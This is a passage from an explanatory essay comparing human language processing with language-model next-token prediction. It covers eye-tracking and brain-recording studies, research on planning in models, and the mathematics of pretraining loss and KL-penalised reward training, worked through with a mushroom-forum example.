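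Readers also reinterpret sentences they have misread, which is quite different from predicting. In "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation," most readers first assume that the suspect showed somebody the file, and have to think again at "deserves". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads readers the wrong way. Adding "that" after "showed" prevents this misreading.

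Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading garden-path sentences to test whether surprisal alone could account for the difficulty. They used ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time increases with each bit of surprisal. From this they predicted reading times for the garden-path sentences and compared the predictions with the measured times. To make sure that a mismatch wasn't due to one bad model, they repeated this with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from different language models.

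The table shows how much harder the misleading sentences were than versions that weren't misleading, averaged over three types of garden-path sentence.

| Measure | Where | Readers | Closest prediction from surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word before moving forward | "deserves" | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| | The next word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers looked back | "deserves" | 92% | 8% |
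| | The next word | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time before getting past the word, after looking back | "deserves" | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| | The next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal did well when readers kept going. When they turned back, the extra time was up to twenty times what surprisal predicted.

Higher surprisal alone can't explain the difference. Even on a generous estimate of 12.4 milliseconds per bit, 25 bits, the highest surprisal that the relevant model assigned to any word in the test materials, would add only 310 milliseconds. Timkey and colleagues also compared words with similar surprisal in ordinary and garden-path sentences. For words of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the next word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. No rule that predicts reading time from surprisal alone could produce both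 averages.

Timkey and colleagues suggest that readers need the extra time to notice that their first interpretation was wrong and build another. Surprisal may measure how unexpected "deserves" is, but readers still have to work out who showed what to whom. The results are also compatible with a large role for prediction in easy reading. Most sentences don't mislead readers, and surprisal predicts reading times fairly well for those sentences.

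### Models that predict too well

The larger language models in the eye-movement study did worse than the smaller ones. They assigned higher probabilities to the misleading sentences, and so underestimated the difficulty even more. Oh and Linzen, who also worked on that study, report the same decline for ordinary reading in research from about 2022 onwards, which used larger models and more training text. In earlier research, models that were better at predicting the next word also better explained how long people spent on each word.

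Oh and Linzen mainly blame the models' memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, which is 150,000 times as many. A model trained on this much text gives a high probability to "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". Many people never knew where Presley was born or have forgotten. Oh and Linzen call today's models "superhuman" predictors, meaning that the models easily predict words that would surprise most readers.

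A model can also use thousands of earlier words without losing any of them. When a passage appears twice, a model gives the words of the second copy probabilities near one. People read the second copy faster than the first, but the speedup is much smaller than it would be if they remembered the passage word for word. Models also have less trouble than people with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", in which the reader has to remember three animals and work out which one ate the malt.

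One of Barenholtz's arguments is that mistakes like "The key to the cabinets are missing" are a sign that people generate language from left to right, as language models do. But according to Oh and Linzen, current language models make this kind of mistake much less often than people do. The mistake may reflect the limits of human memory more than a mechanism that people share with the models.

Some evidence supports the memory explanation. Models trained on less text often fit human reading better, and so do models with restricted access to earlier words. Training a model on some biology or physics text improves its fit to readers who know the subject, but training it on too much worsens the fit. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts rather than experiments that vary what readers know or remember.

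Memory limits don't seem to explain the rereading, though. Timkey and colleagues included models that forget some of the earlier words and models that can consider only a few grammatical structures at once. Neither kind came close to predicting how long people spent rereading. A better model of human forgetting might, but the attempts so far give no reason to assume it would.

Oh and Linzen also suspect that people's predictions are less specific than a model's. Pretraining rewards a model for being confident about "Tupelo". A person who doesn't know the answer may predict a general meaning (a city) but no particular word, which would make the name of any plausible city a little easier to read.

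People do badly when they have to name the exact next word. In the web-page guessing game from *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, 60 people made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. GPT-3 got 56 per cent, and a model about a thousand times smaller still beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their scores stayed between 26 and 32 per cent.

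The game was a little unfair because the players had to guess tokens and weren't used to how the model splits words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In another game, people had to say how likely one token was compared with another. They did worse than a small version of GPT-2, but some found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at putting accurate numbers on their expectations.

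The comparison also depends on whether people's guesses are pooled. Going by the percentages that Goldstein and colleagues give for the podcast, the group's most common guess was right for about 37 per cent of the words, against 36 per cent for GPT-2 and only 28 per cent for the average person. So a model that is about as accurate as a group may still predict better than the average person in it.

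The paper on the guessing games also explains how people could write more coherently than GPT-2 and still predict the next word less well. A writer has to find one reasonable way to continue a sentence, but predicting a stranger's sentence well requires judging the chances of all the ways the stranger might continue, including many that no sensible writer would need to consider. Understanding a sentence is a third task, and a reader who would never have guessed "Tupelo" can still learn from the sentence where Presley was born.

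### How much of the premise survives

The premise holds if it means that context prepares people for what is coming and so makes likely words easier to process. There is also decent evidence that people prepare for some features of a word when the sentence leaves little doubt about it. But only about one in eight words in the podcast was predictable enough for more than 70 per cent of people to guess it. For the other words, the recordings don't yet show whether listeners expect a particular word, a general meaning or nothing very definite.

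The evidence doesn't support the claim that listeners predict words the way a language model does. A listener doesn't need a probability for every possible next word, and a reader who gets lost can go back to the start of the sentence. Listeners may still have an ability to predict that they could use for speaking, even if their predictions are patchy and mostly about meaning.

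## Whether speakers produce words by predicting them

Suppose someone looks out of the window and says "The dog is in the pond." According to the strong version of the equivalence claim, the speaker picks "pond" based on its probability as the next word, given the earlier words and the situation. According to the usual view in psychology, the speaker saw a dog in a pond, wanted somebody to know, and found words for it. The speaker can have good expectations about words under both views, but the views differ on whether the speaker uses those expectations to choose the words.

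### From a message to sounds

The psycholinguist Willem Levelt developed the standard account of word production. *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) divides the process into stages. A speaker starts with a concept, selects a word that expresses it, assembles the word's parts and then its sounds, and finally prepares and makes the speech movements. To say "dogs", for example, the speaker goes from the idea of several dogs to the noun "dog", adds the plural "-s", and turns the result into a sequence of sounds. A sentence also needs grammar to order its words.

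People produce two or three words a second in fluent conversation, and they can start to name a clear picture within 600 milliseconds of seeing it. They monitor their inner speech as well as what they hear themselves say, so they can catch some mistakes before anyone else hears them.

In this theory, the concept determines the word. Levelt (1993), in *Lexical Access in Speech Production*, describes the problem as selecting the right word for "the concept at hand", without mentioning the words before it. Someone who wants to tell a friend about a cassowary needs the word "cassowary", however unlikely it is after "I saw a". Its low probability may slow the speaker down, but it doesn't make them say a more likely word, such as "chicken".

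Much of the evidence for the theory comes from people naming pictures one at a time, and real conversation is harder to explain. Gordon (1999), in *Naming versus referring in the selection of words*, objects that the theory doesn't extend naturally to pronouns. After mentioning the dog once, a speaker will probably call it "it", and the concept of a dog can't explain the change. Earlier words clearly matter here, but they seem to matter because they have told the listener which dog is meant, which isn't the same as making "it" a frequent next word.

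Other researchers doubt that the stages run strictly in order. People who mean "cat" sometimes say "rat", partly because the words sound alike, which suggests that sound can influence which word a speaker selects. *Decoding words during sentence production* (Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes newer models in which a word's meaning and sound become active at about the same time. These models differ from Levelt's account on timing, but in all of them the speaker begins with something to say.

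### Recordings of people producing sentences

Speaking moves the face and makes noise, and both interfere with brain recordings, so Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) studied 35 skilled typists instead in *From Thought to Action*. Each typist read a sentence, held it in mind briefly and then typed it, while the researchers recorded the brain's magnetic or electrical activity. They tried to reconstruct from these recordings the context, word, syllable and letter that the typist was producing, and measured when each reconstruction reached half of its best accuracy. Context reached that point first, followed by the word, the syllable and the letter.

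The brain also worked on several items at once. A word took about 0.8 seconds to type, but the researchers could detect it in brain activity from 1.5 seconds before the typist began it until 1.4 seconds after finishing it. At some moments they could detect five successive letters at once.

Levelt's account predicts this order, but so does next-word prediction, because a system that read the words so far, chose the next word and then spelled it out would also go from context to word to letter. "Context" here means a list of numbers that GPT-2 computes from the words up to the current one, so it doesn't measure the typist's message. The typists had also just memorised the sentence, so they didn't have to compose it. Some of the early traces may come from neighbouring words, a problem that Schönmann and colleagues found in recordings of listeners.

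Morgan and colleagues come closer to testing the strong claim. They studied ten neurosurgical patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. The patients first named six cartoon characters while a program learned the pattern of brain activity that went with each name. They then described scenes in which one character did something to another. A question beforehand, such as "Who poked whom?" or "Who was poked by whom?", encouraged them to answer in the active or the passive.

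In active sentences such as "The chicken poked Dracula", the pattern for each character appeared as the patient said its name. In passive sentences such as "Dracula was poked by the chicken", both patterns stayed active throughout, mainly in two frontal regions, one favouring the subject of the sentence and the other the object. So the brain was processing both nouns at once, even while the patient was still saying "Dracula". A summary published with the final version, *Decoding words during sentence production with ECoG reveals syntactic role encoding* (2025), describes this less exactly, as planning words in a different order from the spoken one.

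This is a problem for the strong claim, because a speaker who chose each word only when it was due would have no use for the last noun at the start of the sentence. The picture alone can't explain the result, because the patients saw both characters before active sentences too, and those sentences showed no comparable early trace of the object. But the patients had little to decide, since the question suggested the grammar and the picture supplied the characters, from a set of only six. The missing trace in active sentences also leaves open how often speakers plan this far ahead. They may do so more when the grammar is unusual, or a program trained on picture naming may miss plans that the brain stores in another form.

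Two projects recorded brain activity during free conversation, in which people choose their own words. *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* (2025) covers 100 hours of four patients' conversations. Before each word a patient spoke, brain activity matched features of language first and features of speech sounds later. When patients listened, the order was reversed. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) describes recordings of hundreds of neurons in eight patients. Activity just before a patient spoke predicted the meanings of the coming words, their roles in the sentence and how they grouped into phrases.

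Grammar shows a similar difference in timing. In *Diverging neural dynamics for syntactic structure building in naturalistic speaking and listening*, speakers mostly built a phrase's structure before saying the word, and the amount of structure they had to build helped predict how long they paused. Listeners fitted words into a structure as they heard them. The researchers think speaking and listening use the same grammatical knowledge, which would support the middle version of the equivalence claim. But people seem to use that knowledge differently when they speak.

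The most detailed recordings come from *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, tried to say about 20,000 sentences. Each had electrode grids in the brain, and each grid was 3.2 millimetres across. Even patches this small carried information about the previous, current and next word at the same time. But as in the typing experiment, a visual cue showed the patients each sentence. One early peak in the word signal coincided with the cue, so it probably came from reading.

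Detecting a word in brain activity before a person says it doesn't show how the brain produced the word. A speaker who drew every word from next-word probabilities would also have brain activity representing "pond" just before saying "pond". None of these experiments separated the two accounts, which would require changing what speakers expect without changing what they want to say, and seeing whether they say a different word.

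### Stock phrases and quick replies

Some human speech does look like continuing a sequence. A waiter says "Enjoy your meal", and the customer answers "You too" because that reply usually follows a kind wish, then notices too late that it doesn't fit. Greetings, apologies and small talk contain a lot of wording like this. Stock phrases such as "at the end of the day" are similar, because the first few words prompt the rest. The strong claim may be roughly right about these cases, but they are weak evidence of how someone explains a new problem at work, where there is no familiar reply to give.

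The speed of conversation is better evidence that prediction helps people speak. The gap between turns is often only about 200 milliseconds, but the patients in Morgan and colleagues' experiment typically took 1.14 seconds to start describing a scene. Someone who needed that long to prepare a reply, but answered after 200 milliseconds, would have to start preparing it about 0.9 seconds before the other person stopped talking. At two or three words a second, that is two or three words before the end. So listeners must often predict how a sentence will end while they prepare their reply. But they are predicting the other person's sentence, not their own reply.

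People can also turn a prediction of someone else's words into speech, as when they finish each other's sentences. If a friend says "We could meet on, um ...", someone might offer "Thursday?" This is an unusual way to speak, because the person offering the word is trying to say what somebody else meant.

The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod explain this ability by proposing that a listener covertly imitates the speaker and uses their own production system to work out what they would say next in the speaker's place. They also propose that speakers predict how their own words will turn out and check the words against the prediction. In their account, unlike in active inference, the command to the muscles is separate from the prediction.

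If they are right, speaking and predicting use many of the same mechanisms, as the middle version requires. But their proposal does not support the strong version. They explain how listeners predict words by saying that listeners start to produce them, so they need a separate explanation of how people produce words. Explaining production as prediction would then be circular.

### The shopper and the detective

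A wrong guess about a friend's sentence is a different kind of mistake from a wrong word in one's own. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing the list. But if the detective wrote down butter for that purchase, the detective's list is wrong.

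Philosophers often call this a difference in "direction of fit". The shopping is supposed to fit the shopper's list, while the detective's list is supposed to fit the shopping. The metaphor is harder to apply to the future. In *Direction of Fit*, Kissine (2007) compares wanting it to rain tomorrow with believing that it will. If tomorrow is dry, the world has failed to match the person's mind in both cases. In *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, Frost (2012) rejects direction of fit altogether and argues that Anscombe was distinguishing mistakes in judgement from mistakes in performance.

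Anscombe also had a test for statements about the future. She defined "prediction" broadly enough to include orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of what will happen, and told them apart by what would justify them. Suppose the detective and the shopper both say on Thursday that the shopper will buy butter on Friday. The detective would justify this with evidence, for example that the shopper buys butter every week, while the shopper would give a reason for buying it, for example that there is none left at home.

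By this test, a speaker's next word is normally like something the shopper buys. Someone who means "cat" and says "rat" corrects the word to fit the meaning. Someone asked why they said "pond" will answer that the dog is in the pond, not that "pond" is common after "The dog is in the". The friend who offered "Thursday?" is more like the detective, because the guess was wrong if the other person had meant Friday, even if Thursday would have suited everyone better.

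A speaker may have only a vague idea of what to say, like a shopper who goes out for "something for dinner" and decides in front of the shelves. And the speaker's reason for saying "pond" doesn't show how the brain found the word. Anscombe's example gives us grounds to deny that speakers forecast their own words, but it doesn't rule out that probabilities help select them.

A model in pretraining is like the detective. The text already exists, and if it has "margarine" where the model gave most of the probability to "butter", the training procedure adjusts the model and leaves the text alone. When the trained model writes, there is no existing text to match. If it gives "butter" a probability of 0.9 and "margarine" 0.1, and the random draw lands on "margarine", the software adds "margarine" and continues without correcting the word or the probabilities. The predictions are now used to produce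 the text, as if someone had taken the detective's forecast of next week's shopping to the shop and used it as a shopping list.

This comparison leaves out anything the model may have selected in advance. If a model selects a word early and then generates text that leads to it, it has something more like the shopper's own list.

### Words that a model chooses in advance

A language model emits one token at a time, but it may already have chosen a later one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to write the second line of a rhyming couplet. A model can improvise, writing token by token and looking for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line, or it can choose the rhyme word first and write a line that leads to it.

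Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending "like a starving rabbit". The network's features are patterns of internal activity that go with particular words or ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended with "a powerful habit", and the earlier words changed to suit the new ending. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the feature for the rhyme itself gave a line ending in "jaguar".

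The researchers also added a planned word to 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the model ended its line with that word. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, as Jacopin points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026). Either their tools missed some plans or the model doesn't always plan.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a strict standard for planning. Something inside the model has to cause a particular later word (forward planning) and also make the model write words that prepare for it (backward planning). Being able to read a later word from the model's internal activity isn't enough. A researcher could predict every future output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the program isn't planning. By this standard, the recordings of human brains are weaker evidence of planning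 than the rabbit experiment, because nobody altered the brain activity for "chicken" to see whether the rest of the sentence changed.

Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models in different sizes. The smallest always wrote "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. When the researchers switched off the features for words like "accountant", models that had been writing "an" correctly did worse. When they made these features five times as active in models that had been getting it wrong, those models did much better. So the features for a word the model hadn't yet written helped determine the word before it.

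The same models planned much less in poetry. The 14-billion-parameter model found a rhyme for about 60 per cent of couplets, but it usually wrote most of the line before using the last word of the previous line to find the right sound. The larger models switched to a different rhyme about 40 per cent of the time when the researchers pushed them towards it, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. The models were planning forward, but they showed clear backward planning only in a few short phrases such as "in the night".

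Other work from 2026 gives different answers. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports both forward and backward planning of rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Jacopin repeated part of the Anthropic experiment on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign of a plan at the line break. When Jacopin added a rhyme word there, the models began the new line with it in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Jacopin then replaced the network's whole internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, the kind of replacement *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses to test whether a model relies on rhyme information stored at a given point. This changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

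These results may be compatible, because the researchers used different models and different tests. Jacopin doesn't regard the negative result as a refutation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than the model tested and the search for features could have missed a plan. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, planning increased with model size, and all the models they examined are small by current standards. A negative result from a small model is therefore weak evidence about the largest ones.

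The planning found so far is modest. A model that has picked "rabbit" before starting the line has a word to write towards, and the line can succeed or fail in reaching it. So drawing tokens one at a time doesn't prevent a model from looking ahead. But planning a rhyme word is much less than planning a message, and several candidates can be active at once, as "rabbit" and "habit" were. The software also draws each token from a distribution, so an unlucky draw can take the line somewhere else.

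Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning in models. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model predicts the next word from the correct article. A model trained on the results of its own writing has to continue from the "a" it wrote.

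## What a language model is trained to get right

Suppose people on a forum often ask "Can I eat this mushroom?" without posting a photo. Half of the replies begin with "Yes", 20 per cent with "Probably", 20 per cent with "No" and 10 per cent with "Which", as in "Which mushroom?" (Each of these first words counts as one token.) Somebody who has never seen the mushroom should ask which one it is, but a base model that learned from this forum as well as possible would ask only 10 per cent of the time.

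### How pretraining scores a guess

Pretraining scores the model on one observed word at a time. If the model gave probability q(*w*) to the word *w* that came next, the score is

loss = −log₂ q(*w*)

This is the surprisal of the word, measured with the model's own probabilities, and lower is better.

Each training case therefore has only one right answer. But the same question gets "Yes" on one page and "Which" on another, and no set of probabilities can give both words a low loss, so training can only lower the average loss. The table compares a model that matches the forum's percentages with a more confident model, which puts 97 per cent on "Yes" and 1 per cent on each of the other words.

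| First word | Share of replies | Loss of the matching model | Loss of the confident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Probably | 20% | 2.32 bits | 6.64 bits |
| No | 20% | 2.32 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Which | 10% | 3.32 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Weighted average | | 1.76 bits | 3.34 bits |

The confident model has a lower loss than the matching model when the reply begins with "Yes", which is half the time, but its loss on the other replies is so high that its average is nearly twice the matching model's. Even a uniform guess of 25 per cent for each of the four words would do better, with a loss of 2 bits. Yet if the matching model and the confident model each had to pick one word, both would pick "Yes" and be right half the time, so their accuracy is the same even though their losses differ.

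The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true shares of the replies. Adding a little to q(*w*), the model's probability for a word, lowers the loss in proportion to p(*w*)/q(*w*), where p(*w*) is the word's true share, and taking a little away raises it in the same proportion. In the confident model this ratio is about 0.5 for "Yes" (0.5/0.97) and 20 for "No" (0.2/0.01), so when a little probability moves from "Yes" to "No", the gain for "No" lowers the loss about 39 times as much as the reduction for "Yes" raises it. Moves like this can lower the loss until the ratio is the same for every word. Since p and q both add up to one, the ratio is the same for every word only when p and q are equal.

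The average loss has two parts:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(*w*) log₂(p(*w*)/q(*w*))

H(p) is the entropy of the replies, 1.76 bits here, and no model that is given only the question can get below it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is zero only when they match, and 1.58 bits for the confident model.

A perfectly trained base model gives "Yes" a probability of one half, because half of the forum's repliers wrote it. The objection that training assumes a single correct next word is therefore true of each training case, but not of the model that training produces.

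In real training, the exact same question rarely turns up thousands of times, and the network never receives a table of percentages. It has to estimate them from similar questions with one reply each. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the mushroom is safe to eat. As the explainer *next token prediction* on Sebastian Raschka's website points out, this training doesn't directly provide labels for factual correctness. If everyone who followed a "Yes" ended up in hospital, the loss would be the same, although the model might learn something from later posts about it.

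### Text, events and responses

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three things that people want from a model's probabilities. Their example is a biased coin. Say that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time:

- **The distribution of text** is how often people write each word. Writers seem to favour "heads", so a model might continue "The coin landed on" with "heads" 80 per cent of the time. Wagner and Abend cite research in which models favoured heads even when the prompt said that the coin was fair.
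- **The distribution of events** is how often each thing happens, which is 60 per cent for heads.
- **The best response** is the most useful thing to say. Someone who has to guess an unseen toss should say "heads" every time and will be right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who said "heads" only 60 per cent of the time, to match the coin, would be right just 52 per cent of the time.

Pretraining trains a language model to match the distribution of text. That distribution would match the distribution of events only if people reported everything that happened, accurately and in proportion, which they don't. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention a banana's colour when it is yellow.

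The same problem arises with beliefs. Wagner and Abend use a survey of American adults to imagine a model that answers "Is Earth flat or round?" in roughly the proportions the survey found: round 80 per cent of the time, flat 10 per cent, and unsure 10 per cent. This model would imitate the public very well, but it would give one person in ten the false answer that the Earth is flat.

On the mushroom forum, "Yes" and "Probably" together make up 70 per cent of the text. That is the share of repliers who were willing to say the mushroom is safe, not the probability that it is. "Which" doesn't belong in the distribution of events, because it doesn't describe the mushroom as safe or poisonous. It is probably the best of the four responses, though, and a model that aimed at the best response would give it every time. Aiming at the best response is closer to choosing what to say than to forecasting,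 although Wagner and Abend call it "response prediction".

A base model can sometimes give good responses anyway, if the people who wrote its text did. If everyone in the training text who guessed the coin knew about the bias and guessed sensibly, they all said "heads", so the model will say "heads" every time too. If the prompt includes a few earlier threads in which a mushroom expert always asks for a photo, that should also make "Which" much more probable, because the model is then continuing text that probably comes from the expert. The pretraining target is therefore what would come next in text with the same beginning, rather than what an average person would write.

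The three targets also matter for measuring how sure a model is. Suppose a model is asked for someone's date of birth, and the evidence favours one date with 60 per cent confidence. Wagner and Abend argue that a model that aims at accuracy should give that date every time, and could add in words that it isn't sure. Its probability of generating the date would be close to 100 per cent, but this wouldn't be overconfidence. They therefore criticise several studies that treat the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it.

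They are right that the two can differ, but their rule of always giving the most likely answer applies only when all mistakes are equally bad and there is nothing better to say. If 70 per cent of the mushrooms in a wood are safe to eat, "Yes" is the most accurate guess about whether any one of them is safe, but it is a terrible reply because a wrong "Yes" could poison someone.

### Situations that the text doesn't record

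It may seem odd that half of the repliers said "Yes" to a question without a photo. Perhaps they knew something that isn't in the text. Some may have gone on the same walk, or seen the mushroom in the asker's kitchen. Here is one way in which three situations could produce the forum's percentages:

| What the repliers know | Share of cases | Yes | Probably | No | Which |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
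| The mushroom is safe | 60% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| The mushroom is poisonous | 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nothing about it | 20% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| All cases together | 100% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

A model trained only on the text never sees the left-hand column. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, describes what it learns instead as an average over the hidden situations *z*:

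p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, *z*) × p(*z* | text)

A model can match the average frequency of each reply exactly and still predict poorly in a particular situation. Suppose a stranger now asks the same question and the model has no information about the mushroom. People who replied without that information said "Which" half the time and "Yes" one time in ten. The model produces "Which" one time in ten and "Yes" half the time, because most of the replies it was trained on came from people who had seen the mushroom.

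The missing information accounts for about 1.05 bits of the loss. Someone who knew the situation in each case and matched the percentages in that row would have an average loss of 0.71 bits, while the best text-only model has 1.76. A larger network, more training, a better algorithm or more text of the same kind wouldn't remove this difference.

Corielli calls this difference a "sufficiency gap" and proves that it can make an ideal model overconfident. In one example, a sequence of 0s and 1s comes either from a source that strictly alternates or from a fair coin. Suppose the sequence has alternated so far and a model correctly infers an 80 per cent chance that it comes from the alternating source. The model should assign a probability of 90 per cent to the digit that continues the pattern, which is 80 plus half of the remaining 20. If the source is really the coin, the right figure is 50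 per cent, so the model is overconfident even though it made the best use of a misleading text.

Raising the temperature doesn't help, because it makes the model less confident whichever source produced the sequence. It causes more mistakes when the sequence alternates and gives no information about which source is at work. Evidence from outside the text, such as a photo, a search result or a person's check, can help, but Corielli shows that it must be reliable enough to outweigh what the text suggests. In the example, a signal pointing to the coin makes the coin the likelier source only if such signals are right more than 80 per cent of the time. If they are right 75 per cent of the time, the alternating source is still likelier, with a probability of 57 per cent. The model must also have learned what the signal means, so a photo can help only a network that can interpret images.

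Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove that if an utterance fits several meanings and only the situation settles which one, no system can reliably recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text it learned from. One of their tests uses about 905,000 short lines of subtitles from Chinese television, about a fifth of which had a missing pronoun. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so a line meaning "Do you have chewing gum?" may contain no word for "you".

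Cheng and Cotterell trained a small network to work out the pronoun from the internal activity of six language models. By their calculation, no method could get more than about 93 per cent of the lines right. Copying the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessing "I" got 85 per cent right, and the language models hardly improved on this crude rule. Three of the six had also learned from images, but this didn't make up for not seeing the scene.

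This test is harsher than a conversation with a chatbot because the models received each line by itself, while a chatbot has the earlier messages, which often show who "you" is. The models also fell well short of the 93 per cent limit, so it can't be the only reason they did badly. They had at most 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell think larger models might get closer to the limit. But no model can work out from "Can I eat this mushroom?" which mushroom the person is holding unless the person describes it or shows it.

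### Training on rewards

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss on better text. Developers collect example replies that somebody considered helpful and train the model to give them high probability. If 90 per cent of the example replies to questions like the mushroom one begin with "Which", the model minimises its loss by giving "Which" a 90 per cent probability as the first word.

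In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply instead of matching an existing one, and the reply receives a reward, *r*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a second network trained to predict which replies people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same mathematics for both, since they differ only in where the reward comes from.

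If reward were all that counted, the best model would always give the highest-scoring reply. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the distribution *p* that the model started with. The new distribution, π, then has to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖p)

where β sets the price of moving away. The starting distribution is often that of a model that has already been through fine-tuning, but here it can be the forum's percentages. At the best π, there is nothing to gain by moving a little probability from one reply to another. This requires r(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/p(*y*)) to be the same for every reply *y*, and rearranging gives

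π(*y*) = p(*y*) × exp(r(*y*)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) includes a proof that this is the only best solution for any β above zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update on evidence. The starting distribution is what one believed before, and the reward plays the part of new evidence about which replies are wanted.

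Suppose replies beginning with "Yes" or "Probably" earn a reward of 0, "No" earns 1 because it is at least safe, and "Which" earns 3. The table shows the best distribution for three values of β. Its last row gives the effective number of first words, which is 2 to the power of the entropy. This number would be 4 if the model chose evenly among four words.

| First word | Reward | Before | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
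|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 50% | 40% | 15% | 1% |
| Probably | 0 | 20% | 16% | 6% | under 1% |
| No | 1 | 20% | 22% | 17% | 3% |
| Which | 3 | 10% | 22% | 62% | 95% |
| Effective number of first words | | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

With β at 1, the probability of "Which" rises from 10 to about 62 per cent. Its reward is 3 higher than that of "Yes", so the odds of "Which" against "Yes" are multiplied by exp(3), or about 20, and rise from 1:5 to about 4:1.

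The penalty explains why the probability of "Which" stops at 62 per cent. A model that always produced "Which" would get the full reward of 3 but a penalty of 2.3, leaving 0.7. The mixture in the table gets a reward of about 2.0 and a penalty of 0.8, leaving 1.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a very large β keeps the model close to where it started, while a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the replies with the highest reward.

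The formula multiplies the starting probabilities, so a reply that starts at zero stays at zero. Language models rarely give any reply a probability of exactly zero, but very unlikely replies have a similar problem, because training can reward only replies that the model writes. If a model would ask about the mushroom once in a billion attempts, it might never ask during training, and so never be rewarded for asking. The usual algorithms also only approximate the formula, so a real model's probabilities may differ from those the formula gives.

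### What "prediction" means after rewards

The 62 per cent for "Which" is still a next-token probability, and the software still uses it to draw the next word. But it combines how often people wrote "Which" with how much reward the word earned, so it is a bad forecast of the forum, where only 10 per cent of replies begin that way. It doesn't forecast any other event either. The formula that turned the café customer's wants into probabilities was similar, but it left out what people usually say.

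As McGoldrick points out, pretraining and reward training both make a token more probable after the tokens before it. Pretraining does this when the token came next in an existing text, and reward training does it when the model wrote the token in a sequence that earned a high reward. McGoldrick's two chess programs differ in the same way, since one predicts a grandmaster's move and the other plays to win.

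The penalty puts most models between those two chess programs. A program could learn from grandmasters' games and then receive a reward for each win, with a penalty for playing unlike a grandmaster. It would mostly consider moves that grandmasters play, but it would choose the winning ones more often than they do. Similarly, with β at 1, our model still says "Yes" to 15 per cent of the people who ask about their mushrooms. Those answers are left over from the forum, and no reward supports them. McGoldrick concludes that "next-token predictor" is the wrong way to think about these models. That is certainly true of the 62 per cent, but the description explains the 15 per cent rather well.

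After reward training, "prediction" mostly describes the form of the output, a probability for every possible next token. The chess comparison makes the reward look more reliable than it usually is. Everyone agrees on who won a game of chess, but the reward for a conversational reply may be only an estimate of what a rater would like, and a rater can like a reply that isn't good.

### Why the likeliest text can be untypical

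Choosing a model's most likely reply makes sense if its probabilities measure how good a reply is, but it can produce text that hardly anybody would write if they measure how often people write things.

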